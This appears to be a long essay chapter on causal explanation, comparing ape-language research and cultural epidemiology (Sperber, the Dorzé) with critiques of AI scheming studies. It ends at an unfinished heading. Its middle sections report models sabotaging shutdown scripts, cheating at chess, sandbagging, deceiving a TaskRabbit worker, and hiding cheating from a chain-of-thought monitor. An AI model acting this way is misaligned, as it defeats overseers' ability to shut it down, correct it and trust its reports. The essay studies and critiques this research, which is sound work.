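In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". She may have been combining two signs to make a new name, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. We can't determine which from a single occasion.

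Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could make sentences. *Can an ape create a sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's multi-sign utterances. In two-sign combinations, signs such as "more" tended to come in a particular position. Neither memorisation nor a habit of position seemed to explain this, so it looked like grammar. When the researchers studied videotapes, however, they found that the teacher's preceding signs had prompted most of Nim's utterances, and they withdrew the conclusion that Nim was using grammar.

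The chimpanzee Nim once produced sixteen signs in a row, ending "give me eat orange give me you". Terrace suggested that chimpanzees had learned to keep signing for what they wanted until someone gave it to them. That explanation is simpler than attributing grammar to Nim, but it is compatible with his wanting the orange. So it is possible to reject an ambitious claim about an animal's mind and still attribute mental states to it.

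### Four criticisms of research on scheming

Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. In a famous case, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had pretended to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. People who repeat the story seldom add that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Since the full transcript is not public, outsiders cannot check what other hints the model received.

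Summerfield and colleagues also complain that studies often lack a hypothesis and a control condition. In one experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly in a test, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. It did, as we would expect if models tend to follow instructions. In another, researchers counted how often models cheated at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the researchers also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although it may just have been playing badly.

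The theoretical criticism is that nobody has specified what would count as evidence of scheming. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes pursues the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model instructed to recommend dessert A but also told that dessert B is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it sometimes recommended A and sometimes B. Yet they think this result would be formally the same as those in many papers on scheming, where one of the goals is to shut down and the story is much more sinister.

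The dessert example is most useful as a control. Researchers could keep the conflict between the instructions the same and change only the story. If a model ignores the instruction about desserts as often as the one about shutting down, the result is not specific to shutdown. If it ignores the shutdown instruction much more often, something about shutdown makes a difference. The example does not show that the behaviour is harmless, because a model that vacillates between goals can still disable a safety mechanism, whether or not it would vacillate in the same way over desserts.

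Summerfield and colleagues object to exaggerated interpretations, especially ones that use words for mental states. One team showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test. The models did better than chance, and the team concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. But a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Summerfield and colleagues don't want to ban such words, but they ask researchers to use "deception", for example, only with evidence that the model kept an accurate representation of the facts while its output was false.

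### What the critics' opponents say

One researcher whose experiments Summerfield and colleagues criticise has publicly accepted much of their argument, but replied that the need for controls depends on what an experiment is for. Researchers need controls to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave in ordinary use, because it is easy to get a model to do almost anything by asking. One demonstration may be enough to show that a model is capable of something, if the behaviour is too sophisticated to happen by chance. If a developer claims that its model never breaks a certain rule, a single counterexample refutes the claim, even if the situation is contrived.

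This is a good defence of contrived experiments, but not of attributing intentions to the model. It is useful for a developer to learn that its model can write a blackmail message, even without knowing whether the model intended to blackmail anyone.

The same researcher rejected Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about mental vocabulary. They compare a model with an actor, who may play a gangster without wanting to hurt people. The researcher replied that we need such words to describe the characters a model plays, above all the default assistant that people use, which is similar to Marks and colleagues' view of the Assistant. Others have added that we can't define strategic deception without mentioning mental states. These replies show that the vocabulary is legitimate, but not that any particular experiment has produced the evidence Summerfield and colleagues ask for. The two sides may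 disagree less than they seem to.

The history of animal research also offers an opposite lesson. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* recalls that for much of the twentieth century neither behaviourists nor naturalists tried to explain animal behaviour by mental states, and that the minds of apes, crows and octopuses have since surprised scientists. Summerfield and colleagues concede a different weakness in their comparison: chimpanzees stayed much the same, while models improve every few months. A criticism of experiments on one generation of models may therefore not apply to the next.

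### Models that resist being shut down

Experiments on whether models resist shutdown avoid several of these faults, because researchers have run them many thousands of times and changed one thing at a time. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, gave models a series of easy maths problems in a simulated computer environment. The model runs a command to request each problem. After a few problems, it receives a message that the next request will shut the machine down. It can make the request and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown script and carry on. In an early set of runs, o3 sabotaged the script 79 times out of 100.

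In these runs, the model was not told to permit the shutdown. Palisade's researchers added that instruction in later runs. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. The models differed greatly. Even when explicitly instructed not to interfere, some interfered in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96 to 98%), which is too often to be an occasional random slip.

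The wording of the instruction made a difference, as one might expect, since clearer and stronger instructions should have more influence. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where an application's developer sets general rules, than when it was in the user prompt, where the person using the application makes requests. This was surprising because OpenAI, for one, trains its models to prioritise developers' instructions over users'.

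Neither a wish to survive nor a wish to finish the maths would give a model a reason to care where the instruction appears. The position seems to cause the behaviour without being a reason for it, like the clerk's tiredness. When Palisade's researchers reported their early results, they said they did not know why the position had this effect.

### Changing the instructions

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro resists shutdown. The team built a similar environment and counted the model as complying only if its very next action was to make the request that shuts it down. They ran each version 1,000 times.

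| What the instructions and environment specify | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrives | 7% |
| A shutdown message may arrive, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same priority, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No stated priority, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

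In the other 93% of runs, the model often tried to submit its answers early or save its results instead of sabotaging the shutdown. A conscientious person might do the same if nobody had told them what to do about a shutdown.

The team began with the model's chain of thought. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it had written that it needed to complete its task, or at least to avoid losing its progress. This suggested that the instructions to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown conflicted, and that the model had no clear way to rank them. The researchers tested this explanation instead of relying on what the model wrote. When they stated which instruction took priority, the resistance disappeared.

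The result rules out a drive to survive that overrides clear instructions, in that model and that setting. If Gemini had such a drive, we would expect at least some resistance when it was about to be wiped. A small remaining rate is still possible. If the true rate of resistance were 0.3%, the probability of seeing none in 1,000 runs would be

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 5%,

so the experiment can exclude rates much above 0.3% but not a rate of one in 10,000.

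Stating the priority does little by itself to distinguish a weak wish to survive from a weak wish to finish the task, because a clear enough instruction could override either. The last row of the table is better evidence. Once the model has submitted its answers, it would have no reason to resist shutdown if it only wanted to finish, but as much reason as before if it wanted to survive. Gemini always complied, and so did o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini in 500 runs each. A goal of finishing the task therefore explains the pattern much better than a wish to survive.

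The evidence that an unfinished task explains models' resistance to shutdown is not quite conclusive. Palisade's researchers found that every model they tested resisted more when they added that this was the only copy of the model and would never run again. They noted that this prompt was particularly unrealistic and that the models may have treated it as fiction. Google DeepMind's team mentioned wiping the model only in the version that also gave shutdown priority. A sharper test would be to tell the model that it will never run again, give no instruction about priority, and shut it down after it has finished its task. Resistance would then be hard to explain by an unfinished task.

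### What both sides accept

One of Palisade's researchers has replied that his team and Google DeepMind's largely agree, although many people took DeepMind's result as a refutation of Palisade's. He said that the models' resistance to shutdown comes substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade never claimed it came from a general wish to survive. The title of the paper by Schlatter and colleagues is consistent with this, since it attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks.

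Accounts differ on how much clear wording reduces resistance to shutdown. With Google DeepMind's instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tested o4-mini in Palisade's own environment. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's wording, although a sample of 100 can't exclude a rate of 2 or 3%. Another experimenter rewrote the prompt as a scoring system. The model earned points for the maths when no shutdown was imminent, and only for shutting down when one was. Resistance fell to zero in 100 runs for both o3 and o4-mini, and to one in 100 for a third OpenAI model, codex-mini.

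Palisade's researchers found that OpenAI's reasoning models often disabled the shutdown script even when told that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than its own prompts. Both sets of instructions are clear to a human reader, so "ambiguity" can't be the whole explanation. Some other difference in wording matters, and nobody has identified it.

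The Palisade researcher argued more generally that so many prompts are possible that one can nearly always find wording that removes a given behaviour and, with enough effort, can probably find wording that produces it. It therefore matters how hard people searched. He said that Palisade found shutdown resistance in about the second thing it tried, which is a reason to think it was not a rare accident of phrasing.

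A reader of Google DeepMind's post thought the instructions with the advance warning were not very ambiguous, arguing that someone taking a maths quiz who has been told to let people take their pen would not hide it. One of the team replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because the problems were trivially easy and the warning was dramatic, so the model might take the warning to be part of the puzzle. The runs in which Gemini did not comply provide some evidence for this. Its chain of thought included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of those runs without the advance warning and 89% of those with it.

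Another critic argued that the finding should worry people even if no model wants to survive. Almost any goal is easier to achieve without being shut down, so a model that is given a new goal each time may work out each time that it should avoid shutdown. One of the Google DeepMind researchers answered that a goal from the prompt is much less dangerous than one the model carries between situations, since people can add to the prompt that permitting shutdown always comes first. The critic doubted that anyone could write such exceptions for every harmful thing a capable system might find useful. They agreed about what probably happened in the experiment but disagreed about whether instructions will continue to control what models do.

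"The model was trying to finish the task" and "the model wanted to survive" are both causal explanations of the shutdown results, and both attribute a goal, something like a desire, to the model. If the model was trying to finish the task, we would expect full compliance when the shutdown comes after the task. We would not expect this from knowing only that stating the priority raised compliance from 84% to 100%. Attributing this goal therefore improves the explanation, as it does for the agent that opened a second job, though the model may have the goal only in this kind of situation.

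### Why deception is hard to label

To call a model deceptive, we have to know more than that it pursues a goal, and this is hard to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, argues that building a detector requires examples that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest, and that nobody yet has enough of them.

A scale adapted from research on animals distinguishes between kinds of deception. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when something threatens it. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Only the poker player deceives strategically, and this is the kind of deception that would let a model undermine the tests people use to check it.

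A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines just the same when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably has a habit too, and need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

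We could run a similar test on the address-correcting agent. Suppose it corrects all 812 records but reports that it stopped at 500, and that it does this in 44 of 100 runs when its supervisor can't see the log and in 3 of 100 when she can. The report evidently depends on what the supervisor can know. But if training penalised false reports only when a log was visible, the agent might have learned just to report accurately when there is a visible log. To test this, the engineers would need to change what she knows in a way the agent didn't encounter in training, for instance by mentioning to the agent in passing that a colleague watched the whole job. If the false reports stop then too, a rule about logs no longer explains the results.

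Role play adds another difficulty, because researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a role. In one set of tests, the model plays a secret agent who guards documents under the White House and has to answer the President's question about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure. It also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. This answer would count as dishonest under the test, but if the model was writing fiction, it was not trying to mislead anyone. When the three researchers asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications.

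When the researchers told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it said that it was Qwen. This could be taken for a lie, since Gemini normally says it is Gemini. But it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after the researchers told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. The same request nearly always brought it out of other roles, such as a secret agent. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this lasting effect. The researchers conclude that the original prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it was answering honestly.

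The usual way to detect a lie by a language model is to check whether what it says in one context contradicts what it says in another. This method assumes that the model's belief stays the same across contexts. The assumption is usually safe for people, because being told that they are someone else does not convince them. But a change of context meant to elicit a lie from a model may instead change its belief or lead it to produce fiction, and its output could be the same in all three cases.

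Researchers could try to avoid the problem by looking only for statements the model knows to be false. They would no longer have to show that it was trying to mislead anyone, but they would still have to establish what it knows. They could also train a false belief into a model to create a test case with a known answer, but then they would need to check that the training had produced a belief and not just a habit of saying certain words. The three researchers consider both approaches useful and neither sufficient. A false statement is not by itself deception, even if it serves some goal, though this doesn't rule out that models sometimes deceive.

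### Whether stated reasons reveal causes

A model's chain of thought, or its answer when asked why it did something, may not reveal the cause of its behaviour. Palisade's researchers asked models to explain their behaviour after the shutdown experiments. When the instruction to allow shutdown was in the user prompt, models often said that they had disregarded it to follow the developer's higher-ranking instructions. If that had been the cause, moving the instruction into the developer's part of the prompt should have made the models more obedient, but they became less obedient.

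People give mistaken explanations of this kind too. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The share of shoppers choosing each pair rose from left to right, from 12% for the first pair to 40% for the last. Shoppers explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually all denied it.

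Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to what caused their behaviour. They infer a plausible cause from general ideas about why people do things, much as an onlooker would, and are right when those ideas happen to be right. Misunderstanding the question can't fully explain the shoppers' answers. When asked why they had chosen a pair of stockings, they may have looked for its merits, and being on the right isn't one. But they also denied that position had affected their choice when asked about it directly.

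The model that added 36 and 59 made a similar mistake when it described the method taught in school instead of the one Lindsey and colleagues found inside it. This can be explained without supposing that it was hiding anything. It would have learned how people explain addition from its pretraining text, where such explanations are common. It would have learned to add by getting sums right, and nothing in that process made its explanation match its method.

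Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested written reasoning more systematically in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Before each multiple-choice question, they gave models several worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to answer A to the new question, even when it was wrong. One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the pattern, a model wrote that Rooney is a footballer and that the phrase refers to the 18-yard box, and it answered "plausible". With the pattern, the model wrote that the phrase was more likely to belong to American football or golf, and it answered "implausible", which was A. The researchers read 426 explanations for such biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

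Models trained to reason at length before answering do better, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. When a model gave the hinted answer only with the hint present, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

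This design is good because adding the hint is an intervention. A model may sometimes change its answer at random, and the researchers allowed for this. Otherwise, they know that the hint caused the change, so they can compare the model's stated reason with a cause they have established independently.

Some people have inferred that the models were concealing their use of the hint. Summerfield and colleagues object that nobody knows how often such omissions would happen anyway. This is a strong objection to calling the omission deceptive, though not to the finding that the chain of thought leaves out a cause. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also left out a cause, and they had nothing to hide. To support a charge of concealment, researchers would have to show that a model leaves out the hint because of what a reader would think. Chen and colleagues found some evidence for this, since models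 tended to mention improper hints less often than innocent ones. But people rarely admit in their working that they copied from an answer key, so a model that imitates human text might leave out improper hints for that reason.

Training can also cause a mismatch between what a model writes and what it does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote about doing so in its chain of thought. When they penalised it for writing about cheating, it stopped writing about it but continued to cheat. Rewarding a model for an honest-looking chain of thought may therefore make the chain of thought uninformative.

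Written reasoning is better evidence when a model could not have done the task without it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that current models are much less capable when they can't write out their thoughts, and that the most sophisticated examples of deception its researchers know of all involve models that did. If a model writes down a plan too complicated to work out silently and then carries it out, the text was very probably among the causes of its behaviour. An explicit statement of deceptive intent is then strong evidence of deception, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of honesty, especially as models become able to do more in the computation behind each token.

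### Asking a model about its own states

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that a model's account of itself can be more accurate than an outsider's account based only on general ideas about how people think. They trained models to choose between things such as flats and holidays using randomly chosen weights, so that one model might give natural light a large weight and noise a very small one. The training examples never mentioned the weights. When the researchers then asked the models how much each feature counted, the answers matched the weights fairly well, and further training made them more accurate. General knowledge of what people look for in a flat could not have revealed random weights. A model might still have worked them out by simulating some choices and inferring the weights from the results, which is a reliable method but does not detect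 the cause directly.

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model's reports about its internal states depend on those states. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations while it answered an unrelated question, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept in only about 20% of trials. It almost never reported one when nothing had been injected, so lucky guesses do not explain the successes. The model also sometimes named the concept before writing anything related to it, so in those cases it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

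In another experiment, Lindsey replaced the model's reply to a question about a painting with an unrelated word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it apologised and called the word an accident. When he reran the conversation and injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. What it said about its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text of the conversation. Such reports can also be wrong, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the internal state that led the model to accept it as intended.

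## Causal accounts of how ideas spread among people

When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into a model, the idea came from outside it. People also get most of their ideas from outside, by listening to and watching one another, and a few of these ideas last for centuries. Social scientists often explain why these ideas last by saying that they express a society's values or help hold it together. Sperber denied that interpretive generalisations explain why a practice lasts, and he has proposed a causal account.

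### Two rules for causal explanation

Sperber (2001), in *Conceptual tools for a natural science of society and culture*, describes "naturalistic causal explanation" as a game that anthropologists could play alongside the ones they play already. It has two rules:

1. Recognise a phenomenon only if you understand its material existence well enough to justify giving it causal powers.
2. Make a causal claim only if you can describe a mechanism, in enough detail that neighbouring sciences could reasonably be asked to fill in the gaps.

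Many entities that social scientists cite, such as "capitalism" or "ideology", violate the first rule as they stand. Sperber would either drop them or break them down into small events involving individuals. He borrows this approach from epidemiologists, who explain an epidemic by what happens inside people who fall ill and by how they infect one another. He calls his version an "epidemiology of representations", which covers both mental representations, such as memories, and public ones, such as utterances and pictures.

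Beliefs might seem to break the first rule too, because we identify them by their content, which is abstract. The story of Goldilocks is the same story in a book, in speech and in someone's memory, though these have almost nothing physical in common. Sperber accepts that abstract properties have no causal powers. He answers that we know from computers how a physical process can systematically respect relations of content, and that the cognitive sciences are beginning to explain how brains do so. He also admits that nobody has a fully convincing theory of what gives a physical state its content, so beliefs satisfy his first rule only if that work eventually succeeds.

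### Chains of beliefs and desires

Sperber uses the term "cognitive causal chain" for a sequence in which every link is both a cause and a relation between contents. For example, on Halloween Mrs Jones hears her doorbell and infers that someone is at the door. She remembers what day it is and that she enjoys giving sweets to children, guesses that there are children outside, and decides to open the door. The ringing causes a perception that represents it, and her premises both cause and justify her conclusion. Davidson thought that a reason has to make sense of an action and also cause it. Sperber's concept extends both requirements to perception, memory and inference.

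A causal chain is social if it runs through more than one person. For example, when Billy rings a doorbell because he wants the door opened, he causes Mrs Jones to form the intention to open it. People can also form such a chain without communicating. When a group first walks through the bush to a landmark, they flatten the grass, and later walkers step in the same places because it is easier to walk there.

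A social chain is cultural if it keeps a representation or practice stable across a population, which most chains don't do. In one of Sperber's examples, Carol tells Bob how she made a fuss at a supermarket, Bob tells Ted that she made a fool of herself, and Ted mixes this up with another story when he tells Alice. Alice remembers only that Ted accused women of behaving absurdly in department stores. When Goldilocks spread only by word of mouth, it survived because enough listeners remembered it and wanted to retell it.

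Sperber wants a natural science of society, and his causal chains include beliefs, desires and intentions, along with the things people say, make and do. He excludes interpretive generalisations offered as explanations, and large entities that nobody has connected to a mechanism. His work is a good example of explaining behaviour by its causes, but it does not support explaining behaviour without beliefs.

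In *Models of Culture*, Risjord claims that Sperber's explanations rely on mental mechanisms below the level of the person and give no role to people's choices. Sperber has encouraged this reading by comparing people, in *Individualisme methodologique et cognitivisme* (1997), to the places where an infection happens rather than the agents that cause it. But choices are prominent in the case Sperber describes in most detail.

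### Divination in a Dorzé household

The Dorzé live in southern Ethiopia, where Sperber did fieldwork in 1970 and 1971. They usually explained misfortune by *gomé*, a word for both breaking a taboo and the harm that follows. Adults could list hundreds of taboos, including ones against killing a snake or riding a dog. People consulted diviners to find out which taboo someone had broken. Some diviners read the entrails of sacrificed animals, while others, known as seers, relied on a special gift.

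A weaver called Albazo had recently become head of his household after his father's death. In September he sacrificed a lamb at a festival, and the diviners found a "*gomé* of mother's insults" in its entrails. Albazo agreed that his mother had insulted him because he had bought clothes for his wife, Maté, but none for her. He made amends. The next month Maté's eyes hurt for several days and she went to a seer, who told her there was a "*gomé* of honey". She remembered eating some honey that Albazo kept for offerings and confessed to him, and he made an offering.

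Maté followed the customs of her people when she went to the seer, but those customs also allowed her to try traditional medicine or wait for the pain to pass. Sperber suggests that her mother-in-law had just won a small victory, and that by going to the seer Maté made sure the next ritual would be for her own sake. She could also have told the seer that honey meant nothing to her, and Albazo could have ignored her confession. A different decision at any of these points would have changed what happened. Sperber concludes that the custom recurs because many people, for their own reasons and in varied circumstances, tend to act in similar ways, and that the custom does not explain their decisions.

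There is little evidence for Maté's motive. Sperber says only that her ability to foresee the effects of her visit may have been decisive, so the mechanism is plausible but untested. He and a colleague followed the rituals of forty households for seven months. With records like these, researchers could check whether wives consulted seers more often soon after a ritual had favoured their mothers-in-law.

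A later change is better evidence that individual consultations shape the custom. After the 1974 revolution, Ethiopia's Marxist government denounced taboos about seniority as reactionary, and people often denounced senior men, including most of those who read entrails, as bourgeois. According to Sperber, people became less willing to accept diagnoses involving seniority, and seers blamed sorcery more often. The government had also condemned belief in sorcery, so if its ideology had acted on the Dorzé's beliefs as a whole, we would expect both kinds of explanation to decline. The change makes more sense if diagnoses involving seniority had become awkward to give and to accept.

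### What counts as copying

The best-known rival account is memetics, which began with Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Dawkins called a unit of culture, such as a tune or a catchphrase, a "meme", and proposed that memes spread by imitation much as genes spread by reproduction. Blackmore's *Gene and Meme* states the general principle that evolution is inevitable whenever information is copied with variation and selection. For example, people who hear a tune sing it with small changes, and the versions that others pick up most often become common. Memetics comes closer than Sperber's account to explaining spread without attributing beliefs, since we can count the copies of a tune without knowing what anyone thinks of it.

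But when one thing causes another that resembles it, the second is not always a copy. Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, sets three conditions for B to be a true replication of A:

1. A, together with background conditions, causes B.
2. B resembles A in the relevant respects.
3. The process that produces B gets the information that makes B resemble A from A itself.

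Laughter meets the first two conditions. One person's laugh sets off another's, and the two sound alike. However, the second person already knew how to laugh, so the first laugh triggered the second but did not supply its form.

Sperber makes the same point with drawings. Suppose one person sees a figure and draws it from memory, the next person draws that drawing from memory, and so on. After several people, a meaningless scribble will have changed a great deal, but a five-pointed star will still be a star. People probably recognise the star and draw one from what they already know, rather than copying it more accurately than the scribble. If somebody draws one arm crooked, the next person is likely to straighten it. We could test this by putting a star with a crooked arm into the chain and checking whether later drawings keep the fault.

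The Pudding, an online magazine, ran a real chain in which each person traced the previous person's sketch. According to FlowingData's *flipbook drawn by strangers on the internet* (2024), every shape turned into a scribble, even those that began as a single line or a circle. Tracing meets all three conditions about as well as anything people do by hand, but the shapes did not stay stable. Familiarity is not enough either, since circles are as familiar as stars. The likely reason is that people who trace copy the previous person's mistakes, whereas people who draw a circle from memory start again from what they know.

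*More Memetic Misunderstandings* defends memetics by arguing that genes do not explain hairstyles, yet nobody thinks this refutes genetics, and that memetics can likewise survive the discovery that people do not learn the sound of a laugh by imitation. This is a fair answer to the laughter example alone. To threaten memetics, Sperber needs to show that much of culture is like laughter or the star.

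Sperber's main evidence is how people communicate and learn. In *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005), he says that a speaker's words do not fully encode what she means, so listeners have to infer it from the words and what they already know. Imitation involves similar inference. Someone who watches a cook make a soufflé wants to make a good one, and has no reason to reproduce the cook's exact gestures or the faults in the result. *Inference versus imitation in cultural creation* likewise argues that accurate transmission of culture is the exception.

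Still, people have to get some things from others almost exactly. Nothing about dogs would lead a child to call them "dogs", so a child who learns the word must get its sound from other speakers. Cognition and Culture's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* (2015) cites a finding that how fast words change is related to how often people use them. If frequent words change more slowly, one explanation is that people hear them often enough to correct their mistakes, which would be evidence for copying.

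In *Hanging On To The Edges*, Nettle (2017) holds that some cases of culture resemble genetic inheritance more than others. That seems right, so researchers have to find out how much people copy in each case.

### How ideas can be stable without accurate copying

Sperber argues that ideas can last even if people change most of them when passing them on, because the changes tend to go in particular directions. He calls the forms that ideas tend towards "attractors", and the process is known as attraction. Some attractors are the same everywhere, while others are specific to one place and time.

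Suppose a story has two versions, A and B. When people retell A, it turns into B 10% of the time, and when they retell B, it turns into A 30% of the time. If p is the share of A now, its share after one round of retelling is

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

A population that starts with 10% A goes to 36%, then to about 52%, then to 61%, and settles at 75%. One that starts with 100% A falls to 90%, then 84%, and also settles at 75%. At that point, the 10% of A stories that turn into B and the 30% of B stories that turn into A each make up 7.5% of all stories, so the shares stay the same although individual stories keep changing.

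Nobody in this example prefers A or tells it more often. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that selection is one of several forms of attraction. True replication is also a special case, in which both rates of change are zero.

### Whether selection and copying explain more

Researchers who model cultural evolution mathematically have replied that Sperber underestimates selection and copying. Henrich and Boyd (2002) showed that a population can preserve an idea accurately even if individuals copy it badly. In an invented example, listeners mistake version A of an idea for version B, or B for A, 10% of the time. If each person repeats what they heard from one teller, a population that starts with only A moves towards half A and half B. If each person hears three tellers and adopts the version they heard most often, it settles at about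 94% A.

A population that started with only B would settle at about 94% B, so the starting point decides the outcome here, whereas it made no difference to the final mix in the attraction example. Researchers could therefore start several groups with different versions and see whether they converge. They would need to run the test for many rounds, because attraction can be slow. If the rates of change were 1% and 3%, the population would still settle at 75% A, but it would take 25 rounds of retelling to get from 10% to 52%, instead of two at the original rates.

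Henrich and Boyd made the first formal model of attraction and found that when attraction and selection both operate, selection alone determines the outcome. In *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, Claidière and Sperber (2007) reply that this result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. They argue that if attraction only makes some changes more probable than others, both attraction and selection affect the outcome.

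Suppose people tell version B of the story twice as often as version A. If neither version ever turns into the other, selection acts alone and B takes over completely. If they change into each other at the original rates, the population settles at 50% A. One in three tellings is then of A, so the share of A in the next round is 0.3 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5. Attraction alone would have given 75% A, so we need both selection and attraction to explain the result.

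### Whether attractors explain anything

It is better to treat an attractor as a pattern in how people change what they pass on, and to look for the causes of that pattern in their memories, interests and surroundings. Otherwise, one might object that calling version A of a story an attractor only repeats the fact that most people end up telling it. Sperber invites this objection when he writes that stabilisation by attractors is "the main force driving cultural evolution", as if an attractor pulled stories towards it. But he also says that attractors have quite diverse causes.

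Researchers can still use the rates of change to make predictions. They could tell version A to 100 people and version B to another 100, and ask each person to retell it once. If 10 of the first group tell B and 30 of the second tell A, the researchers should expect about 75% A in a village where the story has circulated for a long time. If they find 50%, another factor is affecting the proportion. For example, villagers might tell B twice as often.

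This would not explain why B so often turns into A. Perhaps A has an ending that people expect from other stories. The researchers could then give B that ending and see whether people stop changing it. They would need an experiment like this to learn why the story changes.

### Interpreting beliefs before explaining them

Risjord also argues that cognitive explanations depend on earlier interpretations. Before we can explain why the Dorzé believe in *gomé*, we have to work out what they believe by interpreting what they say and do. So anthropologists can't replace interpretation with psychology.

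The case of Maté supports Risjord. If she thought the seer meant honey that she had accidentally spoiled, then her confession had nothing to do with her husband's privileges, and Sperber's explanation of it is wrong. A mistake about what someone believes carries over into any causal explanation that cites the belief. But a failed causal explanation can also show that the interpretation was mistaken. Risjord suggests treating interpretation and cognitive explanation as parts of a single body of theory. Sperber could accept this, since he allows careful interpretations as evidence.

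Julia Tanney makes a different objection in *Investigating cultures* (1998). Sperber had complained that a marriage is not the kind of thing one can look at. Risjord reports that Tanney replied that a friend's marriage might be falling apart even if the friend and everyone else believed it was sound. An account that mentioned only people's ideas about the marriage would then miss that it was falling apart.

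Sperber's chains can include more than ideas. A couple might talk less each month without noticing, and their silences have causes and effects. But the failing marriage may be a better explanation of the eventual divorce than a list of silences, just as the shape of Putnam's peg is a better explanation of why it will not fit than a list of its atoms. Sperber's first rule is reasonable if it requires us to say what a failing marriage consists of, but too strict if it stops us from citing the marriage at all.

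### Criteria for a causal account of spread

Three criteria for explaining how an idea spreads come from Sperber:

- The account identifies what spreads as particular things in people's minds or surroundings, such as memories, utterances or paths.
- It describes the mechanism by which each of these leads to the next.
- If it claims that people copy the idea, it shows that the resemblance comes from the original and not from what they already knew.

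The objections to his work suggest three more:

- If the account cites beliefs, it says how the researcher identified them and what would show that the researcher was wrong.
- It measures how people change an idea separately from how often they pass it on.
- It predicts something the researcher did not use in constructing it, such as where a group with a different starting point will end up.

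## Causal accounts of how behaviours spread among models

Behaviours can pass from one language model to another because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, and because AI agents read one another's messages. Researchers can test accounts of this process more strictly than accounts of how a human practice such as Dorzé divination spreads, since they can often rerun the process with one thing changed. But copies of a model have the same weights, so they may behave alike even if none has influenced another, a problem that is much less severe in studies of people.

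### Why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

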